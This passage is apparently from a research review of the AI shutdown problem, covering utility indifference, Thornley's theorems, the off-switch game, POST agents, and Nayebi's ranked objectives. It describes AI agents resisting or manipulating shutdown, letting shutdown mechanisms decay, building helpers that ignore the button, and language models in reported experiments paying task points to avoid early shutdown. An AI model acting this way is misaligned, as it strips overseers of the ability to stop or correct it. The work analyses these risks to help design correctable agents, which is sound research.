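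An agent built in this way provably shuts down after someone presses the button, and it will not give up anything, however small, merely to change the probability of a press. Before the press, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues the normal goal and believes nobody will ever press the button.

That belief causes a problem. Suppose that keeping the shutdown mechanism working reduces utility by 0.1, and a failed shutdown would have a utility of −50 under the shutdown goal rather than 4.

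| | Continuing | Shutdown before top-up | Top-up | Shutdown after top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent maintains the mechanism | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Agent lets it fail | 10 | −50 | 60 | 10 |

The agent lets the shutdown fail because the compensation cancels the penalty in full. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the agent gains and however bad the failed shutdown is. In their example, an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. Utility indifference therefore violates the fourth condition, on building other agents. Soares and colleagues think this defect is hard to fix because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

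The agent can also exploit the top-up. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected value is 5. It could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when continuing is worth 10. The top-up makes shutdown worth as much as continuing is worth on average when nobody presses the button, so the agent now expects 10 either way and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, since the agent acts as though arranging to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it.

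Later work describes these failures more precisely. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version of indifference under which an agent may still have reason to modify itself to remove its shutdown button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list conditions under which utility indifference does work. One is that the agent can still obey a shutdown request whatever it did beforehand, which assumes away the problem on the building site. They also analyse a fix called causal indifference, in which the agent plans for a shutdown request as if its actions could not affect whether one came. Such an agent prepares for shutdown and avoids building disobedient helpers, but it has no incentive to keep its operators properly informed.

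In 2015, Soares and colleagues concluded that a corrigible solution to the shutdown problem "does not yet exist". *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later described an agent design that meets six conditions for corrigibility if several assumptions hold. For example, the agent's normal goal must contain no explicit incentive involving the shutdown button, and its builders must take some physical precautions.

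### Indifference and sensible bets

It might seem that a cleverer top-up could solve these problems. Audere (2023), writing on the forum LessWrong in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, showed that one kind of trouble is unavoidable. The proof concerns two conditions on an agent that pursues some goal and is supposed not to care whether a certain event happens:

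- Weak indifference: if one action does better than another when the event happens, and also does better when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. It will not sacrifice any of its goal to change the event's probability.
- Sane pure bets: if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value.

No agent can always satisfy both without its preferences forming a cycle, although both look harmless. In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, one of them will win, and the agent should not care which. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive peacemaker, so the country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges a fee of 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

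| Courier goes to | Bet on | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. Switching the bet to Southland leaves the odds of the war unchanged and raises the expected value from 0.1 to 0.8, so sane pure bets requires the switch. Sending the same bet to Southland saves the fee whoever wins, so weak indifference requires that too. But Southland will now probably lose, so sane pure bets requires the agent to switch the bet back to Northland. Sending that bet to Northland saves the fee again and returns the agent to its original plan. The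 agent prefers each plan to the one before it, so its preferences form a cycle. Audere shows that such a case exists for any goal that ranks at least one outcome above another.

An agent built with the 2015 top-up satisfies weak indifference, so it must make bad bets. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when somebody is almost certain to press it.

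Audere concludes that a solution to the shutdown problem has to break at least one of the conditions, preferably in a limited and harmless way, not that the problem is unsolvable. One reader of the proof argued that a corrigible agent should break the sane pure bets condition anyway. For example, an AI meant to raise human intelligence could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes everyone love the AI. Nobody would press the button in either case, so an agent that makes sane pure bets chooses the virus. This is a good objection to treating the condition as a requirement for safety, but the proof still shows that a designer cannot simply require both indifference to the button and ordinary good judgement about everything else.

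### Thornley's three theorems

The theorems of Soares and colleagues apply to agents that maximise expected utility. A critic could reply that real agents need not be so tidy. Thornley assumes less. His agents have beliefs about what will follow from their actions, and preferences among whole histories and among lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. The First Theorem concerns situations in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. It has six conditions:

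- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care whether it tried to tamper with the button, only about what else happens.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
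- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a larger chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a smaller one.

Any agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the button pressed.

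The agent's choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed. What follows a press is therefore the same whichever of the three actions the agent took, except for the fact of having taken it. The agent does not care about that fact, so it is indifferent among the three versions. The same holds for what follows if nobody presses the button. Each action is thus a gamble between the same two prospects, shutdown and continuing, at different odds. In the earlier example, the chance of shutdown is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it interferes. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers continuing also prefers a larger chance of it, so it interferes. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers shutdown acts to make shutdown more likely.

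An agent could avoid this result by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows why that is difficult for a useful agent. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, the condition that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent has no preference between two lotteries and prefers a third to one of them, it also prefers the third to the other.

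Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. It might discover from zero to five facts before an early shutdown, or from zero to five in a longer run, and in each case it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with five, it must prefer that long run to a short run with two facts, and prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most six of the 36 possible pairs of short and long runs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent cares whether it is shut down early.

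Interference also uses time and energy, but that may not deter a patient agent. The Third Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories if it does equally well at every step of both and someone presses the button at the same step. Under these assumptions, Thornley shows that any agent willing to accept less now for more later will sometimes accept less now to influence a later press. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, as a useful agent should. Then it would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

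*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, concludes from the theorems that what makes an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. That is a fair reading of the last two theorems, but only for agents that meet the other conditions. Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to finding a solution. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition, so for each one he asks whether anyone could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would help.

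| Condition dropped | Theorems that use it | Way of dropping it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | All three | Utility indifference | The agent lets the button fail and manages the news |
| Transitivity | All three | No specific proposal | Hard to see how this would help with shutdown |
| Backward Induction | First | An agent that never thinks one step ahead | Hard to see how it could be useful |
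| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | Training the agent to dislike tampering | The dislike may be too narrow or too weak |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | No specific proposal | Hard to see how this would help with shutdown |
| Better Chances | First | An agent that ignores better odds | It could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Completeness | Second and Third | Gaps in the agent's preferences | Thornley was still exploring this route |
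| Patience | Third | Rewarding early results more than late ones | Every degree of impatience makes the agent less useful |

Utility indifference breaks Option Set Independence because the top-up depends on the agent's other options. When shutdown is topped up to match an option worth 10, the agent is indifferent between the two. If the agent then gains access to an option worth 12, shutdown becomes worth 12 as well, and the agent prefers it to the option worth 10. Gaps in preferences instead remove the preference about the button that the First Theorem needs as a premise.

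Training an agent to dislike tampering seems the most natural answer, and Thornley gives it the most attention. A developer could lower the agent's reward whenever it blocked someone's path to the button. The agent would probably learn not to block the path, but it might not learn to avoid making misleading arguments or threats, building decoy buttons, or creating copies of itself that ignore the button. Even a general dislike of tampering might be too weak if the agent later found an opportunity far better than any it had met in training.

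After what he calls a cursory look, Thornley finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. His conclusion is a judgement about what people know how to train, which could change, and is not part of any theorem.

### When somebody asks

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof of the First Theorem but denies that it describes the situation that matters. In his view, the theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked for anything. He asks only whether an agent would shut down when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe and people had asked it to stop. His example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but once its owner tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it.

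He therefore adds an earlier step, at which people may ask the agent to shut down. A request changes two things.

It gives the agent information. People seldom ask for an emergency shutdown without a reason, so a request is evidence that carrying on could end badly. Suppose that the agent in the first example values a disaster at −100, and that a request leads it to put the chance of one at 10%. Continuing is now worth

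0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1,

which is less than the 4 it assigns to shutdown. The First Theorem still applies, but the agent now seeks shutdown, and Thorstad sees nothing wrong with that when the alternative is catastrophe. The off-switch game, a model in which an agent learns what people want from what they do, relies on the same idea.

A request also changes the histories that the agent compares, because one now includes obeying the request and another includes trying to defeat it. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would not be indifferent between them, so it would break the condition on attempted manipulation even if no one had trained it to dislike tampering as such.

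Both replies depend on what the agent cares about. Consider an agent that cares only about discovering facts and gives no weight to what people want. A request tells it that a press is likely, say 95% rather than 50%. It does not make continuing any less valuable, because harm to people does not reduce the number of facts. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3.

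If the agent can still cut the probability of a press to 0.1, it expects 9.4, as before. The request has therefore raised its gain from interfering from 2.4 to 5.1. This agent is indifferent between histories with and without disobedience, so the condition on attempted manipulation holds and the First Theorem applies in full.

Thorstad concedes that his replies fail for agents that are largely unconcerned with human preferences, but says that anyone who expects such agents has to argue for it. Thornley argues that it will be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but an agent can fall short of that and still care enough to stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who is often disobedient but "will not eat me". Many goals would also suffer in an existential catastrophe, so even a selfish agent might want to avoid one. That gives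 the fact-finding agent a reason to change course, though not necessarily to let people turn it off.

An agent can also care a great deal about human feelings and still resist correction. Soares and colleagues describe one whose makers told it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, believing they could correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and it would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. It would have no reason to treat a request to stop as evidence that its goal is mistaken.

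Thorstad has shown that the First Theorem alone does not establish that dangerous agents will resist shutdown. That conclusion also requires the premise that the agent gives little weight to people's requests. But during a halt, nobody can assume the opposite either. An off switch is meant to protect people if the agent has the wrong goal, and Thorstad's replies work only if the goal is right in one important respect.

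*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives mathematical support to the idea that requests matter. It considers an agent whose preferences about shutdown are independent of its preferences about its task. It proves that such an agent must prefer shutdown when people ask for it, and prefer running when they don't, if it is always to avoid blocking a shutdown that people have ordered and causing one that they haven't.

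They also show that training could easily miss this. If the training examples record which outcomes people preferred but not what they had ordered, the agent learns a fixed preference for or against shutdown, depending on which preference was more common in the examples. Even an agent that learns to value obedience may not value it enough. A bonus of 7 for obeying would be enough in the original example, where continuing is worth 6 more than shutdown, but it would fail once the agent found a task worth 20. Since an agent may face any number of tasks, Benavoli and colleagues argue that no finite bonus is safe in every case.

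### Screening a design

Someone deciding whether to resume could use these theorems to question developers. A developer who claims to have built a useful agent that will leave its shutdown button alone should be able to name which of the theorems' conditions the agent breaks and give evidence that it does. Thornley points out that our confidence that an agent will leave the button alone should not exceed our confidence that it breaks at least one condition. If inspectors thought there was a 60% chance that a system broke any of them, they could not reasonably put the chance that it would leave the button alone above 60%.

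Passing this test would not justify resuming development, because an agent with utility indifference passes by breaking a condition but still lets its shutdown mechanism decay. Failing it would be a good reason to reject a particular design, but making the halt permanent would require an argument that every useful agent must meet all the conditions. Thornley does not believe they must. He expects a solution to consist of a set of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting them accept shutdown, and a way to train such agents.

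## Proposed solutions to the shutdown problem and what they prove

Researchers have also proved positive results, each for an unusual agent design. One leaves the agent unsure of what people want, another removes its preferences about how long it runs, and another gives it several objectives in order of priority.

### Deferring because of uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a certain person's preferences, but which is unsure what they are. The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off; or wait and let the person either allow the action or switch it off.

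Suppose the robot thinks that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the person knows which case holds and chooses accordingly, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore waits. If *U* is the value of the action to the person, the robot's gain from waiting is

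E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot gives up control because the person has information that it lacks.

But people make mistakes, and if the person chooses wrongly with probability *e* in either case, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 6 − 10*e*. The robot then waits only if *e* is below 40%, and a more confident robot waits only if *e* is much lower.

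| Robot's confidence in its plan | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if the person errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10*e* | 0.1% |

In this example, the robot defers as long as it expects the person to make fewer mistakes than it would make alone. That is reassuring for a weak system, but much less so for one that is better than people at most things, including predicting what they want.

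Later papers confirm how much depends on the person's rationality. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, note that a robot already certain of the action's value has an incentive to wait only if the person is rational. A robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but the table shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

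The philosopher Sven Neth replied to this line of work in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), which Thorstad cites as a challenge to the idea. In the model, the guarantee requires the robot to value the chance to learn and to expect the person's choice to reveal what the person really wants. A robot that is wrongly certain that its plan is good expects to learn nothing by waiting, so the slightest disadvantage to waiting or suspicion of human error is enough to make it act. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that when neither side sees everything, telling the person more can reduce the robot's incentive to wait.

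The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues keep this assumption when they add explicit shutdown instructions to a more general version of the game. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that giving an agent this goal seems to require solving the alignment problem first. Like Thorstad's replies, the game therefore offers no protection from an agent with some other goal.

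### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that accepts shutdown even if its goal is wrong. He calls a complete run of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the time until shutdown. The proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length.
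- It has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A when offered the two, and it has no preference if it sometimes chooses A and sometimes B.

His earlier theorems left room for this gap in preferences. If a POST agent must choose between a short run in which it discovers three facts and a long run in which it discovers five, it chooses at random. It still does so if the long run yields fifty. It cares about discovering facts only when it compares runs of the same length.

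Real agents rarely know how long they will run, so they choose between gambles. Thornley calls two gambles same-length if they give some probability to exactly the same run lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, if early shutdown is 1% likely when the agent resists it and 99% likely when the agent allows it, the two options are still same-length. He argues that a competent agent will treat all its real choices as same-length, because it should never give any length a probability of exactly zero. If it did, no later evidence could change its mind.

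The proof that such an agent accepts shutdown has several steps:

1. POST and three conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet imply that the agent has preferences only between same-length gambles.
2. An agent with no preference between some outcomes will not pay to make one of them more likely. Thornley compares it to a customer who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally well and so won't bribe the owner to bias the spin.
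3. The agent is therefore neutral. It never pays a cost to shift probability between different run lengths.
4. It never picks an option if it prefers another that is available, and it chooses at random among the rest.
5. Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every possible length and better at one or more.

An agent that meets these conditions never resists shutdown. In Thornley's example, an agent that has ended up caring only about paperclips can either make one more paperclip or spend the same resources on resisting shutdown.

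| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it could run before shutdown. Resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip in each case, so it allows shutdown.

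Neutrality alone says nothing about many ordinary choices. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance that shutdown comes in between. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown is early and worse if it is late. Thornley therefore adds conditions that produce a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Where an ordinary agent adds up the utility at each length multiplied by its probability,

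Σ *p*ₗ × *u*ₗ,

a neutral+ agent leaves out the probabilities and maximises

Σ *u*ₗ.

In the example, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. If designers want the agent to treat early shutdown as unlikely, they can give less weight to the utility it gets when shut down early. The agent behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do will change when they die. That person would still save money and look both ways before crossing the road, but would not spend anything to live longer. Thornley counts only a specific signal as shutdown, so the agent will still make an effort to avoid other harm, such as being hit by a car.

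### Where the proof stops

The argument depends heavily on the fifth condition, that resisting is costly, and Thornley describes situations in which this condition fails. A paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. It would then be resisting shutdown without wasting any resources. Thornley thinks several separate shutdown mechanisms would deal with such accidents.

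A harder case arises when an agent treats survival as evidence of its power. Suppose an agent that resists shutdown and survives takes this as a sign that it can make 10 paperclips at the next step rather than 2. Resisting now yields fewer paperclips if shutdown is early (0 rather than 1) but more if it is late (10 rather than 3). Neutrality no longer forbids resisting, and a neutral+ agent, which adds up these figures, would resist. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only feeble attempts. In his example, the attempt raises the chance of avoiding early shutdown from 0.1 to 0.1001. His reply is plausible, but it is a prediction about what agents will believe and is not part of the proof.

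Neutral agents can also manage the news, as agents with utility indifference do. Before a coin toss that affects its earnings, an agent might build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the toss goes well. In Thornley's example, building the robot leaves expected earnings at $2 if shutdown is early and raises them from $2.50 to about $3.33 if it is late, so the agent builds it. If the robot costs $1, a neutral+ agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects such schemes to usually be expensive, and says that an agent that doesn't mind early shutdown won't spend extra to hide them.

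The proof also does not rule out an agent building helpers that refuse to shut down. Thornley responds with the practical argument that the easiest way for an agent to get a helper is to copy itself, and the copy will have the same preferences. To build a different kind of agent, it would have to solve an alignment problem of its own.

### Training agents to choose at random

Unlike most earlier proposals, Thornley's includes a way to train the agent. The method rewards an agent less for repeating a run length it has chosen often. Thornley and colleagues tested it in small grid mazes, where an agent collects coins of different values before its time runs out. The agent gets more time if it steps on a square called the shutdown-delay button.

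The agent plays the same maze many times in a row and cannot tell which attempt it is on. On attempt *i*, a coin of value *c* earns the reward

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *N* is the number of earlier attempts in the series that had the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most the agent could collect in an attempt of that length, and λ is a constant below 1, which Thornley and colleagues set to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one on its first two attempts. On the third, choosing long again multiplies its reward by 0.9, and choosing short multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Since the agent cannot keep count, its best policy is to choose the length at random each time and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward over a series of two or more attempts does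 both perfectly.

They measure the two parts separately. The Neutrality score shows how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the run lengths *l*:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*).

With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. It measures random choice in training, not the refusal to pay that the theorem calls neutrality. The Usefulness score is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

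Usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × E(coins | *l*) / max E(coins | *l*).

The 2024 experiments used the simplest kind of learning agent, which stores its policy in a table. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on mazes that were not used in training. The network figures below come from the paper's October 2026 update.

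| Agent | Reward in training | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, same maze | Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Table, same maze | Same-length discount | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| PPO network, new mazes | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO network, new mazes | Same-length discount | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C network, new mazes | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C network, new mazes | Same-length discount | 0.769 | 0.742 |

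In the 2024 maze, agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the delay button almost every time, while agents trained with the discounted reward pressed it about half the time. The discounted-reward agents needed only a little extra training. They also collected a larger share of the coins in new mazes than the ordinary agents did, perhaps because choosing at random stopped them from memorising the training mazes.

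### Language models that still pay to keep running

In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported that a language model had reached near-maximum Neutrality. They later found that some of their results were partly due to the order in which they listed the options. For the October update, they shuffled the options, used larger models and let the models reason before answering.

Each training question described a task and offered a choice of shutdown times. In one, a model analysing data for an economist could shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3 out of 10, or after 100,000 steps with one scoring 9 or 7. The discounted reward trained the model to choose randomly between the analyses scoring 5 and 9 and to avoid the weaker ones. On new kinds of task, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for Neutrality, compared with 0.06 or less after ordinary training. They also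 scored at least 0.99 for Usefulness.

A separate test checked whether the models would give up points to influence their shutdown, which is the behaviour the theorem covers. In one question, a model summarising a legal case had a 65% chance of early shutdown, in which case its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, in which case it would score 9. The model could instead spend time on a script that cut the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowered the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline it because it loses two points whether shutdown comes early or late. In a follow-up test, influencing shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

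| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, discounted reward | Small-gain test, ordinary training | Small-gain test, discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The figures are the shares of answers in which the model gave something up to influence its shutdown. The new training lowered these shares in every case, although the models had never seen questions of this kind in training. Noisier answers alone don't seem to explain the drop. Noise would push the shares towards 50%, but Qwen's share on the small-gain test fell below 50%, and all four models still chose sensibly on most control questions.

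Even so, every trained model paid in about two-thirds or more of its answers on the main test. Under the theorem, an agent that meets the conditions never pays, so each of these models must violate at least one of them. The Neutrality score of gpt-oss-20b was 0.88, close to the average of about 0.90 that a model would get on that test by flipping a fair coin to choose between lengths. It had almost no preference between run lengths when they were certain, yet in three-quarters of its answers it paid to make the longer one likelier. Thornley expects competent agents not to pay to shift probability between options when they have no preference between them. More capable models may prove him right, but these four didn't meet that condition.

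### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that the training buys safety by making agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or two in a long one. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and collects two. An agent trained to be neutral chooses each half the time and collects

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

on average. Its Usefulness score is still perfect, because it collects everything available in whichever run it chose:

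0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 1.

The loss has no upper limit. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and still score 1. Thorstad compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley and colleagues knew that their measure had this feature. They explain that if they counted only coins, an agent could get full marks only by always choosing the longer run, and an agent that prefers longer runs might resist shutdown. In the October update, the team accepts that expected task score is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, and plans to test trained agents on it.

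Thornley also argues that agents choose between guaranteed run lengths only in training. Outside training, every length always has some probability, so a neutral+ agent makes definite choices and invests for the long term. Thornley rejects the kind of comparison Thorstad draws with the tax-dodger. The tax-dodger is wrong to ignore the odds because he prefers freedom to jail, but a POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one.

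This deals with the coin example as a prediction about agents at work, since they would not be flipping coins over how long to run. But it doesn't remove the cost to their users, who do have a preference between the two runs. Another of Thornley's own examples shows this. An agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100 either way. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, and working makes it 1% likely. The expected balances are

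Work: 0.01 × $1 + 0.99 × $101 = $100

Steal: 0.99 × $2 + 0.01 × $102 = $3.

A neutral agent steals, because it ends up a dollar ahead whichever length the run has.

Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in this way. He replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, as often as necessary, because it never resists. Developers would then have to get only one simple property right on the first attempt. Whether this reply supports a decision to resume depends on how bad the first mistake could be. People can retrain an agent that steals $2, but there may be nobody left to retrain one that releases a pathogen because it doesn't mind being shut down afterwards.

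### Ranked objectives

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015. He proves that no single reward can meet all five in every setting that has the following three features. First, shutdown brings a reward of zero for ever. Second, the agent can overwrite its own reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one. Third, some states that people would call catastrophic still bring the agent a positive reward.

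Suppose the agent earns 1 at each step and values each later step at 0.9 of the one before. Continuing is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10,

compared with 0 for shutdown, so it avoids shutdown. If it can replace its reward with a constant 3, it gains 27 from the next step onwards, so it does that too. And it would rather continue in a catastrophe than shut down. Designers could make shutdown more attractive, but the results of Soares and colleagues show that the agent may then seek it.

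Nayebi's alternative has five objectives:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for actions that change what could still be achieved afterwards.
5. The task itself, whose value lies between −*B* and *B*.

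The agent maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights far enough apart that no success at a lower objective can make up for violating a higher one. For example, let *B* be 1, let any irreversible step lower the caution score by at least 0.5, and set the weights at 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An agent that acts without approval loses 2 × 10 = 20 on deference. It could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, or 19 in total, so it waits for approval.

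Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the off-switch game, every optimal agent with suitable weights asks permission whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. It does the task as well as possible only after meeting these requirements. This guarantee doesn't depend on how rational the person is, because the agent is rewarded directly for deferring. In the original game, by contrast, the robot defers only when it expects to learn something.

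The agent still maximises a single number, a weighted sum of its objectives. It avoids the negative theorem partly because its objectives reward deference itself and partly because the one-round game has no action that overwrites the reward. In the longer version, any agents it creates are safe because Nayebi defines creation so that they inherit the same objectives. The proof therefore assumes that the 2015 condition on building other agents is met.

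Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet the corrigibility conditions and still do net harm, or violate them and do good. His own agent does no net harm on average in the one-round game if two further conditions hold. The person must switch it off whenever letting it act looks worse than shutdown, and the result of shutdown must be acceptable on average. The guarantee therefore requires constant human vigilance, which is hard to maintain if an agent asks permission thousands of times a day.

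### When the objectives are learned

Nobody can write down truthfulness or caution exactly, so a network would have to learn them. For one round, Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most

*C* × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where *C* is smaller the wider the margins between the weights. Planning error is the amount by which the agent falls short of its best policy. Model error is the largest gap between the true and the learned objective over all possible histories. With the weights above, *C* is

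1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2.

With perfect planning, the model error would have to be below about 0.0008 to keep the chance of a violation below 1%, although the total score can vary by more than 30 points. The learned objective has to be that accurate in every possible situation, including those missing from the training data, so a network that is only accurate on average would not meet the theorem's conditions.

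The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires each margin to be larger than

2 × (sum of the weights, with the task's multiplied by *B*) × γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later round. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, because the first three weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if

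γ/(1 − γ) < 1/8,

which means that γ is below 1/9. The agent must value the next round at less than a ninth of the present one. Thornley and colleagues used 0.95 for their maze agents. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but larger weights raise both sides of the condition and the limit on γ stays.

The bound on violations also multiplies the error by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …

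with one term for each round. If γ is below 1/9, this comes to more than 400 million after ten rounds. Unless the error is almost unimaginably small, the theorem then says only that the chance of a violation is at most some number larger than 1, which is true of any agent. Another part of the theorem limits the gradual loss of human control, which it tracks on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if no violation occurs, it guarantees only that the chance of passing 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96%. A better proof might give useful bounds, but this one doesn't support the paper's claim to guarantee safety over many steps.

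### Checking an agent that someone has modified

Someone might steal an agent and overwrite its objectives. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can tell, for every modified agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. But Nayebi states that a randomised check can determine in a reasonable time whether the agent will do so within a fixed number of steps.

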